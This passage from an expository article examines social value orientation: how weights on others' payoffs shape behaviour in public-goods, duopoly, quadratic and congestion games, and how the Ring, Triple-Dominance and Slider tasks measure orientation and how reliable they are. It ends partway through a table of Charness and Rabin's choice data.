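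Whether the model uses the sum or the mean of others' gains also changes what it predicts about group size. Suppose each token still returns 0.4 to every member, but the group grows from four to eight. The sum threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.21, because a token now helps more people, while the mean threshold stays at 1.5. If instead the pot always pays out 1.6 times what it receives, each member of the larger group gets back only 0.2 per token. The sum threshold then rises to 0.57 and the mean threshold to 4. Apt and Schäfer also hold this multiplier fixed as the group grows. Their selfishness level rises with the number of players and falls as the multiplier increases, and they note that experimental economists have observed both patterns in free-riding.

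### All or nothing

The thresholds do not depend on how much the others give. They also do not depend on how much the player has already given, because the twentieth token has the same cost and benefit as the first. The model therefore predicts that everyone above the threshold gives everything and everyone below it gives nothing, however much the others give. Only a person exactly at the threshold could give 7 tokens out of 20, because they would be indifferent between all amounts.

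The same thing happens when one person divides a fixed sum of money with another. Jamison points out that no linear model can predict a division in between, although experiments clearly show such divisions. Jamison therefore replaces the linear utility with a curved one.

The all-or-nothing prediction comes from the straight lines in the game as much as from those in the utility. Where the payoffs curve, fixed weights produce graded behaviour. Take two firms that sell the same product at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts they produce, and suppose production costs nothing. Each firm's profit is its amount times the price. If each firm also puts a weight of w on the other's profit, in equilibrium both produce

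q = 1/(3 + w).

| w | Each firm's output | Price | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −2/3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Output falls smoothly as w rises, with no threshold anywhere. Jamison's case of two Jones firms is the row for −2/3: they flood the market in order to outdo each other, and neither ends up ahead. (Cooperation here is between the sellers. Their customers do best when w is −1 and the price is zero.)

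The table also explains why Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for this kind of competition, as they do for their version of the overgrazed common. In terms of w, the players reach the highest joint profit only at w = 1, though a weight of 0.9 comes close. At the joint optimum, a firm that produces a little more barely reduces the pair's total profit but makes a real gain itself. A firm that cares even slightly more about its own profit will take that gain.

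### When more concern leads away from equilibrium, or to a worse one

Positive weights can harm the players as a group, although in the games so far they have helped or at least done no harm. The duopoly belongs to a class called quadratic games, in which players choose amounts instead of one of two moves, and each player's payoff or cost formula contains squares and products of those amounts. In *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria of Two Player Quadratic Games*, Calderone and Oishi (2024) let each player minimise cos θ times their own cost plus sin θ times the other's, where θ is the preference angle. They found that the equilibrium can go to infinity at certain angles, even when both players want to help each other.

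In a small example, two players choose numbers x and y. The first player's cost is 0.5x² − 1.5xy + 1.5y² − x, and the second player's is the same with x and y exchanged. A self-interested player's best reply is 1 plus 1.5 times the other's number. Each player's best replies form a straight line, and the equilibrium is where the two lines cross. If both players put the same weight w on the other's cost, this changes the slope of both lines, and they cross where each player chooses 1/(1.5w − 0.5).

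| w | Each player's number | Each player's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | −20 | 220 |
| 1/3 | No equilibrium | |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

At w = 1/3 the lines are parallel. Near that value they cross very far away, and the players' concern for each other leaves both much worse off than pure self-interest would. Full concern gives the best result.

Calderone and Oishi found the same behaviour in a simulation of two agents whose paths cross. Each agent's cost function rewards following its own straight line, saving effort and keeping its distance from the other. When both agents had a preference angle of 22.5 degrees, the paths stayed close to the self-interested ones, but at about 38 and 57 degrees the equilibrium paths became infinite. This may be partly because the cost function rewards distance without limit, so that being a kilometre apart counts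 as far better than being a hundred metres apart. However, the small example has no such reward and shows the same behaviour. It is also unclear whether players would reach these equilibria. In the example, players with w below 1/3 who took turns giving their best reply would move away from the equilibrium. Calderone and Oishi leave stability to later work.

Congestion games go wrong in a different way. In these games, players choose roads or other shared resources, and the delay on each grows with the number of people using it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, compare the total delay in the worst equilibrium with the lowest total possible, a ratio called the price of anarchy. Their altruism parameter is the same as w applied to the sum of the others' delays. When delays grow in a straight line with traffic, the ratio can be as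 high as

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w),

a result they credit to Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues. It is 2.5 for purely selfish drivers, 2.8 at w = 0.5 and 3 at w = 1. So the more the drivers care about each other, the worse the worst equilibrium can be.

Chen and colleagues give an example with three drivers that reaches this limit. At w = 1, the network has three main roads, each with a delay of twice the number of cars on it, and three side roads, each with a delay equal to the number of cars on it. Each driver has a short route along one main road and one side road, and no two short routes overlap. Each also has a long route, which uses the other two main roads and a different side road. If all three drivers take their short routes, each has a delay of 3, for a total of 9. If all three take their long routes, each main road carries two cars and each driver has a delay of 9, for a total of 27.

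Now suppose all three are on their long routes and one of them considers switching. The switch would cut that driver's delay from 9 to 8, so a selfish driver would make it. But it would also add 1 to the others' combined delay, so a driver with w = 1 sees no benefit and stays on the long route. No single change reduces the total, although all three changing together would cut it by two thirds.

Sharing costs can produce the same trap in a simpler form. Suppose ten people split the cost of a facility that costs 20, when another that costs 1 would serve them all. Each pays 2. Anyone who moves alone to the cheaper one pays 1, but the nine who stay must pay 2 more between them. At w = 0.5, their loss of 2 counts as 1, which cancels the mover's gain of 1, so nobody has a reason to leave. Selfish people would leave, and the bad arrangement would end. In general, Chen and colleagues show that the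 worst equilibrium of such a game can cost n/(1 − w) times the best possible total, where n is the number of players. This ratio grows without limit as w approaches 1.

These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, so they do not mean that altruism usually makes traffic slower. Other bounds in the same paper improve as people care more:

| Total delay compared with the lowest possible | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
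|---|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium, any routes | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Best equilibrium, any routes (at most) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Worst equilibrium, each player picks one resource from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Concern for others makes better equilibria available but also preserves some bad ones. The bad ones disappear when everyone picks one resource from a common list, because a player who moves affects only the resource they leave and the one they join. This holds only if players make definite choices. Chen and colleagues show that if players choose at random, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2, however much they care about others.

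Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, found that when players trade off their own delay against the total, there is often no equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice, although one always exists if every delay grows linearly with traffic. The effect of altruism also depends on the shape of the road network. On some networks, a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers causes worse congestion than if everyone were selfish. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, model such a mix with many drivers, each too small to affect the flow. They look for the conditions that rule out this worsening in series-parallel networks, which consist entirely of roads joined end to end or side by side.

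## Measuring an orientation: the Ring, Triple-Dominance and Slider tasks

*Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) names three tasks that researchers have usually used to measure a person's orientation.

| Task | Questions | A typical question (own amount, other's amount) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring Measure | 24 | (14.50, −3.90) or (13.00, −7.00) | An angle and a consistency score |
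| Triple-Dominance Measure | 9 | (500, 500), (560, 300) or (490, 90) | One of three categories, or none |
| Slider Measure | 6 | Any point on the line from (100, 50) to (85, 85) | An angle |

In the Ring, Triple-Dominance and Slider tasks, people divide points or money between themselves and a stranger. The tasks use different cutoffs between orientations, so the same person can be classified as a competitor in one and an individualist in another.

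### The Ring Measure

The psychologist Wim Liebrand introduced the Ring Measure in 1984. Each of its 24 questions offers a choice between two neighbouring points on a circle of 24 points spaced 15 degrees apart. The example in the table, in dollars, comes from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*. Its two options lie at roughly −15 and −30 degrees on a circle of radius $15 centred on zero. A full competitor would choose the second, giving up $1.50 so that the other person loses a further $3.10.

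To score the task, researchers add up the amounts a person chose for themselves and, separately, the amounts they chose for the other. The two totals define an arrow whose direction is the person's angle and whose length shows how consistently they chose.

Someone with a preference angle of 20 degrees prefers whichever point in each pair is nearer to 20 degrees. They therefore choose the point at 15 degrees both times it appears, never choose the opposite point at 195 degrees, and choose every other point once. If they had chosen every point once, the amounts would add up to zero. Replacing the point at 195 degrees with a second choice of the point at 15 degrees leaves an arrow at 15 degrees, twice as long as the circle's radius. So for a person who fits the two-weight model and makes no mistakes, the Ring Measure gives the preference angle rounded to the nearest 15 degrees.

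Twice the radius is also the arrow's maximum length. *Personality Variables*, an online guide for social dilemma researchers, notes that they often exclude people whose arrow is shorter than 60% of the maximum. Each reversed choice moves the arrow's tip by 13% of the maximum length, so an otherwise consistent person can reverse three choices and still pass. People who answer at random typically produce an arrow about a third of the maximum length, and only a few in a hundred of them would pass.

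The Ring task's drawback is that it asks 24 questions, six of which separate only people with rarer orientations, since everyone with an angle between −45 and 90 degrees should answer them the same way. In the remaining pairs, the options often differ by small, awkward amounts, and some payoffs are negative unless researchers shift the circle's centre.

### The Triple-Dominance Measure

The Triple-Dominance Measure is shorter, and people only choose among three options in each question. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997) print all nine questions in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*. In the question above, 500 points each gives the highest total and no inequality, 560 and 300 gives the chooser the most, and 490 and 90 gives the chooser the largest lead. A person who picks the same kind of option at least six times gets the matching label, and anyone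 else is unclassified. Among 573 people recruited mainly around a university campus in Amsterdam, Van Lange and colleagues counted 248 prosocials, 164 individualists, 46 competitors and 115 unclassified people (20%).

The amounts determine how much concern for the other person someone needs to count as prosocial. A person prefers (500, 500) to (560, 300) if w is above 60/200, or 0.3. This turning point varies from 0.24 to 0.37 across the nine questions, but the rule of six puts the boundary at exactly 0.3, or about 17 degrees. The boundary between individualists and competitors is likewise at −0.3. Altruists have no separate option and count as prosocial, because the equal split also gives the other person the most.

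Under the two-weight model, then, almost everyone should get a label. People without one may have answered carelessly, but they may also want something the model leaves out. Liu, Murphy and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* that someone might make five prosocial choices and four individualist ones to express a partly prosocial orientation. The rule does exclude most careless answers, since someone choosing at random would get a label only 13% of the time.

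A less obvious problem is that participants are told to imagine that the other person is choosing too, and that those choices will also produce points for both of them. Van Lange and colleagues included this to suggest some interdependence, but it brings back the other player's move, which Messick and McClintock had removed. Suppose a woman wants equal outcomes and expects the other person to take 560 and leave her 300. If she chooses 500 each, she ends up with 800 and the other person with 1,060. If she takes 560 and gives 300, both get 860. She would therefore choose the second option and look like an individualist, even though she cares only about equality.

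### The Slider Measure

Murphy and colleagues designed the Slider Measure to produce an angle from only six answers. They started with four points on the circle of radius 50 around (50, 50), one for each common orientation: (50, 100) for the altruist, (85, 85) for the prosocial, (100, 50) for the individualist and (85, 15) for the competitor. Six lines connect these four points, and each line is one question. On the paper form, people choose among nine evenly spaced options on each line, while in the online version they move a slider.

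An invented respondent illustrates the scoring. The amounts are those on the paper form, rounded to whole units.

| Question | One end | Other end | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prosocial (85, 85) | Competitor (85, 15) | (85, 85) |
| 2 | Competitor (85, 15) | Individualist (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
| 3 | Altruist (50, 100) | Prosocial (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | Altruist (50, 100) | Competitor (85, 15) | (68, 58) |
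| 5 | Individualist (100, 50) | Altruist (50, 100) | (88, 63) |
| 6 | Individualist (100, 50) | Prosocial (85, 85) | (93, 68) |

On average this person keeps 86.5 and gives the other 68.2. The formula subtracts 50 from each mean, so that the angle starts from the centre of the circle:

Slider score = arctan[(mean given to the other − 50) / (mean kept − 50)].

Here that is arctan(18.2/36.5), or 26.5 degrees.

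The scale is compressed. A perfect altruist scores 61.39 rather than 90 degrees, and a perfect competitor scores −16.26 rather than −45, because some lines offer no option near the person's favourite point on the circle. On question 2, for instance, even an altruist can do no better than (100, 50). Murphy and colleagues therefore put the category boundaries halfway between the scores that consistent people of neighbouring types would get:

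| Category | Score of a consistent person | Range of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 61.39 | Above 57.15 |
| Prosocial | 37.09 to 52.91 | 22.45 to 57.15 |
| Individualist | −7.82 to 7.82 | −12.04 to 22.45 |
| Competitor | −16.26 | Below −12.04 |

Two of the types have a range of possible scores because each is indifferent between all the options on one question. An individualist keeps 85 whichever option they choose on question 1, and a person who wants the largest joint gain gets a total of 150 from every option on question 5. A person who wants equality scores 37.48, which falls within the joint-gain range, so Murphy and colleagues wrote nine further questions to distinguish equality from joint gain as a motive.

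### What a score says about the weight ratio

Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) provide software for running the Slider task in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure*. They suggest using the tangent of the score as the weight on the other's payoff in an economic model. In their example, a score of 22.8 degrees gives a weight of 0.42. The respondent above would get a weight of 0.50.

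But a person whose utility really is x + 0.5y would have chosen an endpoint of every line, including (50, 100) on question 4, (100, 50) on question 5 and (85, 85) on question 6. Their score would be 37.09, and its tangent gives a weight of 0.76.

Working out the best end of each line for every possible w gives the full list of scores that a person with linear utility can get:

| w | Preference angle | Slider score | Category |
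|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | Below −23° | −16.26 | Competitor |
| −0.43 to 0 | −23° to 0° | −7.82 | Individualist |
| 0 to 0.41 | 0° to 22° | 7.82 | Individualist |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 22° to 23° | 28.61 | Prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 23° to 45° | 37.09 | Prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 45° to 67° | 52.91 | Prosocial |
| Above 2.33 | Above 67° | 61.39 | Altruist |

People who fit the model exactly can get only seven different scores on the Slider Measure, unless they are right at a turning point. Someone who would give up 40 cents to bring a stranger a dollar (w = 0.40) scores 7.82 degrees, as does someone who would give up one cent. A completely self-interested person can also score 7.82 by being generous on question 1, where generosity is free. But between w = 0.40 and w = 0.44, the score jumps by 29 degrees. The Ring Measure distinguishes between people who fit the model more finely, in even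 steps of 15 degrees.

Real Slider scores therefore vary finely because people choose points inside the lines, which linear utility does not predict. People may stop partway because an extra unit is worth less to them the more they already have, or because they like equal amounts, which lie inside the lines on questions 4 and 5. They may also just be compromising between the two ends. Each of these would produce intermediate scores even if the person does not have an intermediate w.

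The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82. They took it to indicate perfectly individualistic choices, but people with a moderate concern for others would also get it. The categories are more reliable than the tangent. For people with linear utility, the boundary at a score of 22.45 separates those with a preference angle below 22.4 degrees from those above it, so the same people count as prosocial by either measure, even where the score and the angle differ by 20 degrees.

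### Midpoints and random answers

Someone who marks the middle of every line keeps an average of 80 and gives the other person an average of 62.5. Their score is arctan(12.5/30), or 22.6 degrees, which is 0.2 degrees above the threshold for prosocial. Crosetto and colleagues' example respondent has almost the same score, at 22.8 degrees.

Random answers scatter around the same value. If every position on a line is equally likely, the standard deviation of the score is about 12 degrees. Roughly half of random answerers then count as prosocial and half as individualist, and fewer than one in a hundred as altruist or competitor. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) found this imbalance when they examined random responses to the three tasks in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*. Careless participants are hard to spot because their scores look like those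 of ordinary people.

The Slider has a check for transitivity. Each question compares two of the four ideal points, and the end nearer to the person's choice shows which one they prefer. The six comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, 24 of which rank the four points consistently. Someone answering at random would therefore pass 37.5% of the time, far more often than they would pass the length test of the Ring Measure or get a label from the Triple-Dominance Measure.

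In Murphy and colleagues' study, 98% of people gave transitive answers on the Slider, but only 55% of the same people were fully consistent on the Ring Measure. The Ring standard is much stricter, because one slip among 24 pairs of similar options is enough to fail. In Liu and colleagues' larger and more varied sample of 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions, most of them students, 10% failed the Slider check. More than a third of people answering at random would pass that check, so if only random answerers failed, about 16% of the sample answered at random. The true share is probably lower, because attentive people make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis and note that most studies do the same. Bakker and Dijkstra propose better ways of screening out inconsistent answers for all three tasks.

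### Do people get the same result twice?

Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people at a European university for three sessions, a week apart. Participants did two of the three tasks in each session, so anyone who attended all three sessions did every task twice.

| Task | Time between tests | People | Same category | Correlation of angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-Dominance | 1 week | 46 | 70% | No angle |
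| Ring | 2 weeks | 44 | 68% | 0.599 |
| Slider | 1 week | 46 | 89% | 0.915 |

The Ring Measure had a slight disadvantage because more time passed between its two tests. The gap in correlations is probably not due to chance, since even with so few people the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (about 0.37 to 0.76 for the Ring and 0.85 to 0.95 for the Slider).

The comparison with the Triple-Dominance Measure is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest. Ten of the 46 people had no category the first time, and nine of them got one a week later, which counts as a change. Of the 35 people who had a category both times, 31 (89%) kept it, the same percentage as with the Slider. The Slider's categories were therefore no more stable here, but it has the advantage of giving everyone a category.

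The tasks produced broadly similar proportions of each type. On the Slider, 58% of people were prosocial, 39% individualist and 3% competitors in one session, and 64%, 34% and 2% in the next. The average across all tasks and sessions was 59% prosocial, 35% individualist and 3% competitors, with 4% unclassified. The classification of individuals was less consistent, with any two tasks putting the same person in the same category between 67% and 75% of the time. The angles from the Ring and the Slider correlated at about 0.65. The Ring was so noisy that the correlation would be expected to reach only about 0.74 even if both tasks measured exactly the same thing, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is due to noise.

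Later studies found lower retest correlations for the Slider. Bakker and Dijkstra, who had no part in designing the task, retested 88 students over a longer interval of three months. The Slider was again the most reliable of the three tasks, but its correlation was 0.698, and 78% of the students stayed in the same category. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) report both figures in their review of earlier retests, in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (*Judgment and Decision Making*).

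Frei and colleagues recruited 1,009 Americans through an online labour market and invited them back for up to five further rounds. The correlation over the first week was 0.79, and all correlations between successive rounds were above 0.7. The 0.79 comes from a much larger and more diverse group than the 0.915, so it is probably the better guide to what a researcher can expect after a week. The correlation falls further over months and years, as it should if some people's orientations change. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed 495 people monthly for half a year, and Frei and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.58 after four years.

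Frei and colleagues also had the same people play a prisoner's dilemma and divide 100 points in a dictator game. Over two years, the correlation was 0.64 for the Slider, 0.45 for the dictator game and 0.33 for the prisoner's dilemma. Part of the difference must come from averaging, because the mean of six answers is less noisy than a single answer. Among the individual Slider questions, the highest two-year correlation was 0.57, for question 4, which runs from altruist to competitor. The questions about degree were much less stable, at 0.38 for prosocial against altruist and 0.26 for individualist against competitor. Frei and colleagues conclude that people are steady about whether to consider the other person at all, but less steady about how far to go. The low correlations may also arise because hardly anyone in the sample was an altruist or a competitor, and a correlation cannot be high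 when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

### Where the competitors go

Competitors are where the tasks disagree most. Liu and colleagues compared the Triple-Dominance and Slider results of their 8,021 participants:

| | Triple-Dominance (people with a label) | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Individualist | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Competitor | 13.7% | 2.7% |

The Triple-Dominance Measure gave no label to 16.8% of participants. Among those it did label, the Slider gave the same label 69.6% of the time. The Triple-Dominance Measure classified 913 people as competitors, but the Slider put 738 of them in another category. These cases made up more than a third of all disagreements between the two tasks.

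Liu and colleagues explain this by what people can express on each question. Every Triple-Dominance question has a separate option for competitors. On the Slider, competitors have a reason to answer differently from individualists only on questions 1 and 2, because on the other four both want the same end of the line. Consistent with this, people classed as competitive by the Triple-Dominance Measure differed clearly from individualists on Slider questions 1 and 2, hardly at all on question 4, and not on the rest.

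The turning points add to the effect. To be classed as a competitor, a person needs a w below −0.3 on the Triple-Dominance Measure but below −0.43 on the Slider, because question 2 of the Slider asks people to give up 15 so that the other loses 35. Someone with w = −0.35 can therefore answer consistently and still be a competitor on the Triple-Dominance Measure and an individualist on the Slider. Similarly, someone with w = 0.35 should be prosocial on the Triple-Dominance Measure and individualist on the Slider. More people should then move from prosocial to individualist than the other way, but the numbers were similar (606 and 647), so noise or motives outside the model must account for much of this movement.

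Liu and colleagues also propose that the mere presence of a competitive option makes prosocials more prosocial and individualists more individualistic. Their evidence is weak. Prosocials were more generous on question 1 than on question 6, but they give up nothing by being generous on question 1 and 15 units on question 6. Individualists had lower angles on question 4 than on question 5, but the end that is best for them lies at −45 degrees on question 4 and at 0 degrees on question 5. The two-weight model predicts both differences without assuming that the competitive option influences anyone's orientation.

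### Real and imagined money

The Triple-Dominance Measure traditionally uses imaginary points, which people are told to treat as valuable, so they give up nothing real by being generous. Van Lange and colleagues checked in a second sample of 136 people whether orientation was linked to a tendency to present oneself favourably, and found no significant link. But the twelve questions they used to measure that tendency had low internal consistency (0.49), so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

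Researchers can pay people for any of the three tasks, although the amounts are often tiny. Murphy and colleagues made each unit worth 50 Swiss centimes, then drew four people per session and carried out one choice for each. Moving from (100, 50) to (85, 85) therefore cost 7.50 francs, but only if the draw picked that person and that choice. In the study by Frei and colleagues, 100 points were worth 50 cents, so the same move cost 7.5 cents, again only if the draw picked it. Scores from such tasks show how people divide small sums, and applying them to larger sums requires assuming that indifference lines are straight.

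Payment also requires a rule for who gives to whom. Murphy and colleagues arranged people in a ring, with each person giving to the next, but Crosetto and colleagues point out that someone in a ring might still give generously in the hope of being treated generously in return. Their software therefore also offers a version in which people are paired, both make their choices, and a random draw decides whose choices count. No one both gives and receives, but each person's choices count only half the time, and Crosetto and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this may change how people decide.

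There is some indirect evidence that paying participants matters. According to a meta-analysis that *Personality Variables* summarises, orientation correlates with cooperation at 0.39 in studies that do not pay participants and at 0.23 in studies that do. Without payment, people who like to appear generous can do so in both tasks without giving up any money, which would raise the correlation even if they would be no more generous than others with real money.

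### From angles to categories

Murphy and colleagues advise against reducing Slider scores to categories, which give people at 22 and 23 degrees different labels but people at 23 and 57 degrees the same one. If scores followed a bell curve, splitting them in the middle would shrink their correlation with any other variable to 80% of its size, and a study would need over 50% more participants to compensate. The actual loss is probably smaller, because scores cluster. Frei and colleagues found one peak near 10 degrees and another near 35, with an average of 23.9. They conclude that people are prosocial on average, since 23.9 is above the prosocial cutoff of 22.45. But this average describes neither group well, and it is close to the score a person would get by marking every midpoint.

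If everyone fitted the linear model, the score could take only seven values, and sorting people into categories would lose very little information. The 2011 data suggest that the finer differences between people's scores are more than noise. The full scores of all 46 participants correlated at 0.915 between the two Slider sessions. For the 44 who were classed as either prosocial or individualist in each session, the correlation would be 0.81 if each score were replaced by that session's label. People seem to repeat their particular compromises as well as their general leaning, even though w cannot be inferred from those compromises.

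Categories can also reveal little about a sample when nearly everyone falls into the same one. In *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder*, Doppelhofer, Löloff and colleagues (2025) gave the Slider to a control group of 50 healthy women in Germany, about three quarters of them students. Of these women, 98% were prosocial, compared with 58% and 64% in the two sessions of 2011. The whole set of tasks paid a bonus of at most €5, but low stakes don't seem to explain the difference, because the participants in Frei and colleagues' study had even less at stake and averaged 23.9 degrees, against 35.6 for the German women. Sex isn't enough to explain it either, since women in Frei and colleagues' study scored only about 2.6 degrees higher than men. Whatever the reason, the share of prosocials in one sample is a poor guide to the share in another.

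Doppelhofer and colleagues compared this group with women who had borderline personality disorder, of whom 29 had Slider scores. The categories barely distinguished the two groups, because 90% of the patients were prosocial too. The scores differed by about three degrees, with 32.4 for the patients and 35.6 for the control group (p = 0.043). The evidence for this difference is weak, because in a Bayesian analysis the data were only about twice as likely if the groups differed as if they did not.

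## Equality and other motives that two fixed weights leave out

A prosocial person, as described so far, wants high or equal outcomes for both people. This description combines two motives, which are to maximize the joint gain and to minimize the difference between the two outcomes. Orientation tasks often offer an option that satisfies both motives, such as the equal split in the Triple-Dominance Measure, so people may choose it for either reason.

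The motives conflict when the other person can gain a lot by getting ahead. Suppose someone has already chosen $85 each over $100 for themselves and $10 for the other. They now choose between:

- $85 for each of us, or
- $80 for me and $130 for you.

A person who wants the largest joint gain gives up the $5, because the total rises from $170 to $210. A person who wants equality stays with $85 each. Preferring equality is consistent, but choosing $85 each both times does not fit the two-weight formula. Turning down the $100 takes a w above 0.2, and anyone with a w above 0.11 should give up $5 to bring the other person $45.

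The six main Slider questions barely separate equality seekers from joint-gain seekers, so an equality seeker's score (37.48) falls within the range for joint gain (37.09 to 52.91). The two must answer differently only on question 4, which runs from (50, 100) to (85, 15). There the joint-gain seeker picks (50, 100), and the equality seeker picks (63, 68), the most nearly equal option on the paper form. On question 5 any answer suits the joint-gain seeker, and on the other four questions both pick the same end.

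### Nine more questions

Each of the nine optional questions that Murphy and colleagues added offers choices along a line that crosses the diagonal of the plane, where both people get the same amount. On the line from (100, 50) to (70, 100), an equality seeker chooses about (81, 81), while a joint-gain seeker chooses (70, 100), for a total of 170. On another line, from (50, 100) to (100, 90), the equal point is about (92, 92), and the highest total, 190, is at (100, 90).

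On three of the nine lines, the total is highest at the end that is better for the chooser. On another three, it is highest at the end that is better for the other person, and on the last three it is constant. So neither a selfish person nor an altruist can be mistaken for a joint-gain seeker on every line.

Researchers score the answers by calculating a person's average distances from the equal points and from the points with the highest total. The index is the distance from the equal points divided by the sum of the two distances. It is 0 for someone who always equalises and 1 for someone who always maximises the total. People who fit the two-weight model score exactly 1 if their w is between 0.6 and 1.67 (31 to 59 degrees), because they choose the same endpoints as someone who maximises the total.

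Murphy and colleagues calculated the index for 79 people from two studies whose answers were all prosocial. Of these, 54% were nearer to equality, 45% were nearer to joint gain, and one person was exactly in the middle. The most common preference was for joint gain (29%), and the people who leaned towards equality varied more.

With 79 people, 54% against 45% is close to a tie. Which group was larger is also uncertain, because Murphy and colleagues report a median of 0.571, which is impossible if more than half of the people scored below 0.5. Someone who marked the middle of all nine lines would score about 0.32, so some apparent equality seekers may have been compromising between the two ends. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all prosocials want the same thing.

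### Equality as a third weight

In 1999 Paul Van Lange proposed an integrative model of social value orientation, which adds a weight on equality to the weights on one's own and the other's outcome. As *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* (2021) summarises it, prosocials pursue both equality and joint gain, while proselfs seek their own gain and care less about equality. If we measure inequality by the size of the gap and set the weight on one's own outcome to 1, the formula becomes

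U = x + b·y − c·|x − y|.

When c is zero, this is the two-weight formula. A prosocial person in Van Lange's sense has a positive b and c, and so wants the other person to do well and also wants the two of them to have equal outcomes.

In *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations*, Eek and Gärling (2008) reject the view that joint gain motivates prosocials. They had earlier run three studies with a total of 157 undergraduates. In one, they added to the Triple-Dominance questions a fourth option that gave the largest total but divided it unequally. Prosocials preferred the equal split. Eek and Gärling conclude that prosocials want outcomes to be equal, and that this differs from wanting to make gaps smaller.

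When equality is out of reach, someone who dislikes gaps still prefers a gap of $10 to one of $50, but someone who cares only about exact equality has no such preference, because neither division is equal. In the plane, the second person's utility gets a bonus only along the diagonal, where both payoffs are equal. Either preference could explain why so many people in Qi and colleagues' slider task chose the point where both received the same amount.

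Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism*, found that individualists, not only prosocials, demanded equal outcomes in interdependent situations. They suggest that fairness norms may override orientation. If so, equality may be partly a rule that people apply in certain situations, which a fixed weight c would not capture.

### A weight that depends on who has more

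Economists have arrived at a similar formula. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, describe a model of inequality aversion that they first published in 1999. For two people it is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

Here α is how much a person dislikes being behind and β is how much they dislike being ahead. Neither can be negative, and β is at most 1. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind feels worse, so α is at least as large as β.

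Only one of the two penalties applies at a time, so on each side of the diagonal the formula reduces to two weights. For a person who is behind, it becomes (1 + α)x − αy, which gives

w = −α/(1 + α).

For a person who is ahead, it becomes (1 − β)x + βy, which gives

w = β/(1 − β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, w is −1/3 when the person is behind and +1/3 when they are ahead. The Triple-Dominance cutoffs are −0.3 and 0.3, so the same person counts as a competitor when behind and a prosocial when ahead. Each of their indifference lines is a "<" with its point on the diagonal, where both people's gains are equal.

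Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a more general version, in which the weights on the other's and one's own payoff always add up to 1. The other's payoff has a weight of ρ when one is ahead and σ when one is behind. (They also let both weights fall if the other person has behaved badly, a form of reciprocity.) All these models can be translated into weight ratios:

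| Model | w when behind | w when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed weights | w | w |
| Third weight on equality | (b − c)/(1 + c) | (b + c)/(1 − c) |
| Fehr and Schmidt | −α/(1 + α) | β/(1 − β) |
| Charness and Rabin, without reciprocity | σ/(1 − σ) | ρ/(1 − ρ) |

For two people, the last three rows are the same model in different notation, but researchers disagree about which values are realistic. Fehr and Schmidt rule out a positive w for someone who is behind. In the third-weight formula, their assumption that α is at least as large as β means that b is never positive, so their player helps a poorer person only to close the gap. Charness and Rabin favour what they call social-welfare preferences, where w is positive whether one is ahead or behind, but smaller when one is behind.

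Letting w change at the diagonal also changes the predictions for social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with a fixed w of 0.5 cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator. An inequality-averse player with β above 0.4 does the reverse, which is closer to the conditional cooperation that many people show.

None of the three measures gives a separate score for resentment of being behind. In every Triple-Dominance option, the chooser is either ahead or level. The Slider includes options that leave the chooser behind, but choosing them always means giving up money to help the other person, so someone who resents being behind answers just like someone who doesn't care. The person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 scores 7.82 on the Slider, the same as a perfect individualist. Only the Ring Measure lets people pay to reduce the payoff of someone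 who has more, and it combines those answers with the rest into a single angle.

### How people treat someone who has more

Charness and Rabin ran 29 short games with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley. In some of them one person simply chose between two divisions, as in a decomposed game. The table shows five of these choices, with the chooser's amount first:

| One option | Alternative | Chose the alternative |
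|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | 69% of 26 |
| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | 49% of 80 |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | 73% of 22 |
| (600, 300) | (500, 700) | 33% of 36 |
| (200, 800) | (0, 0) | 0% of 36 |

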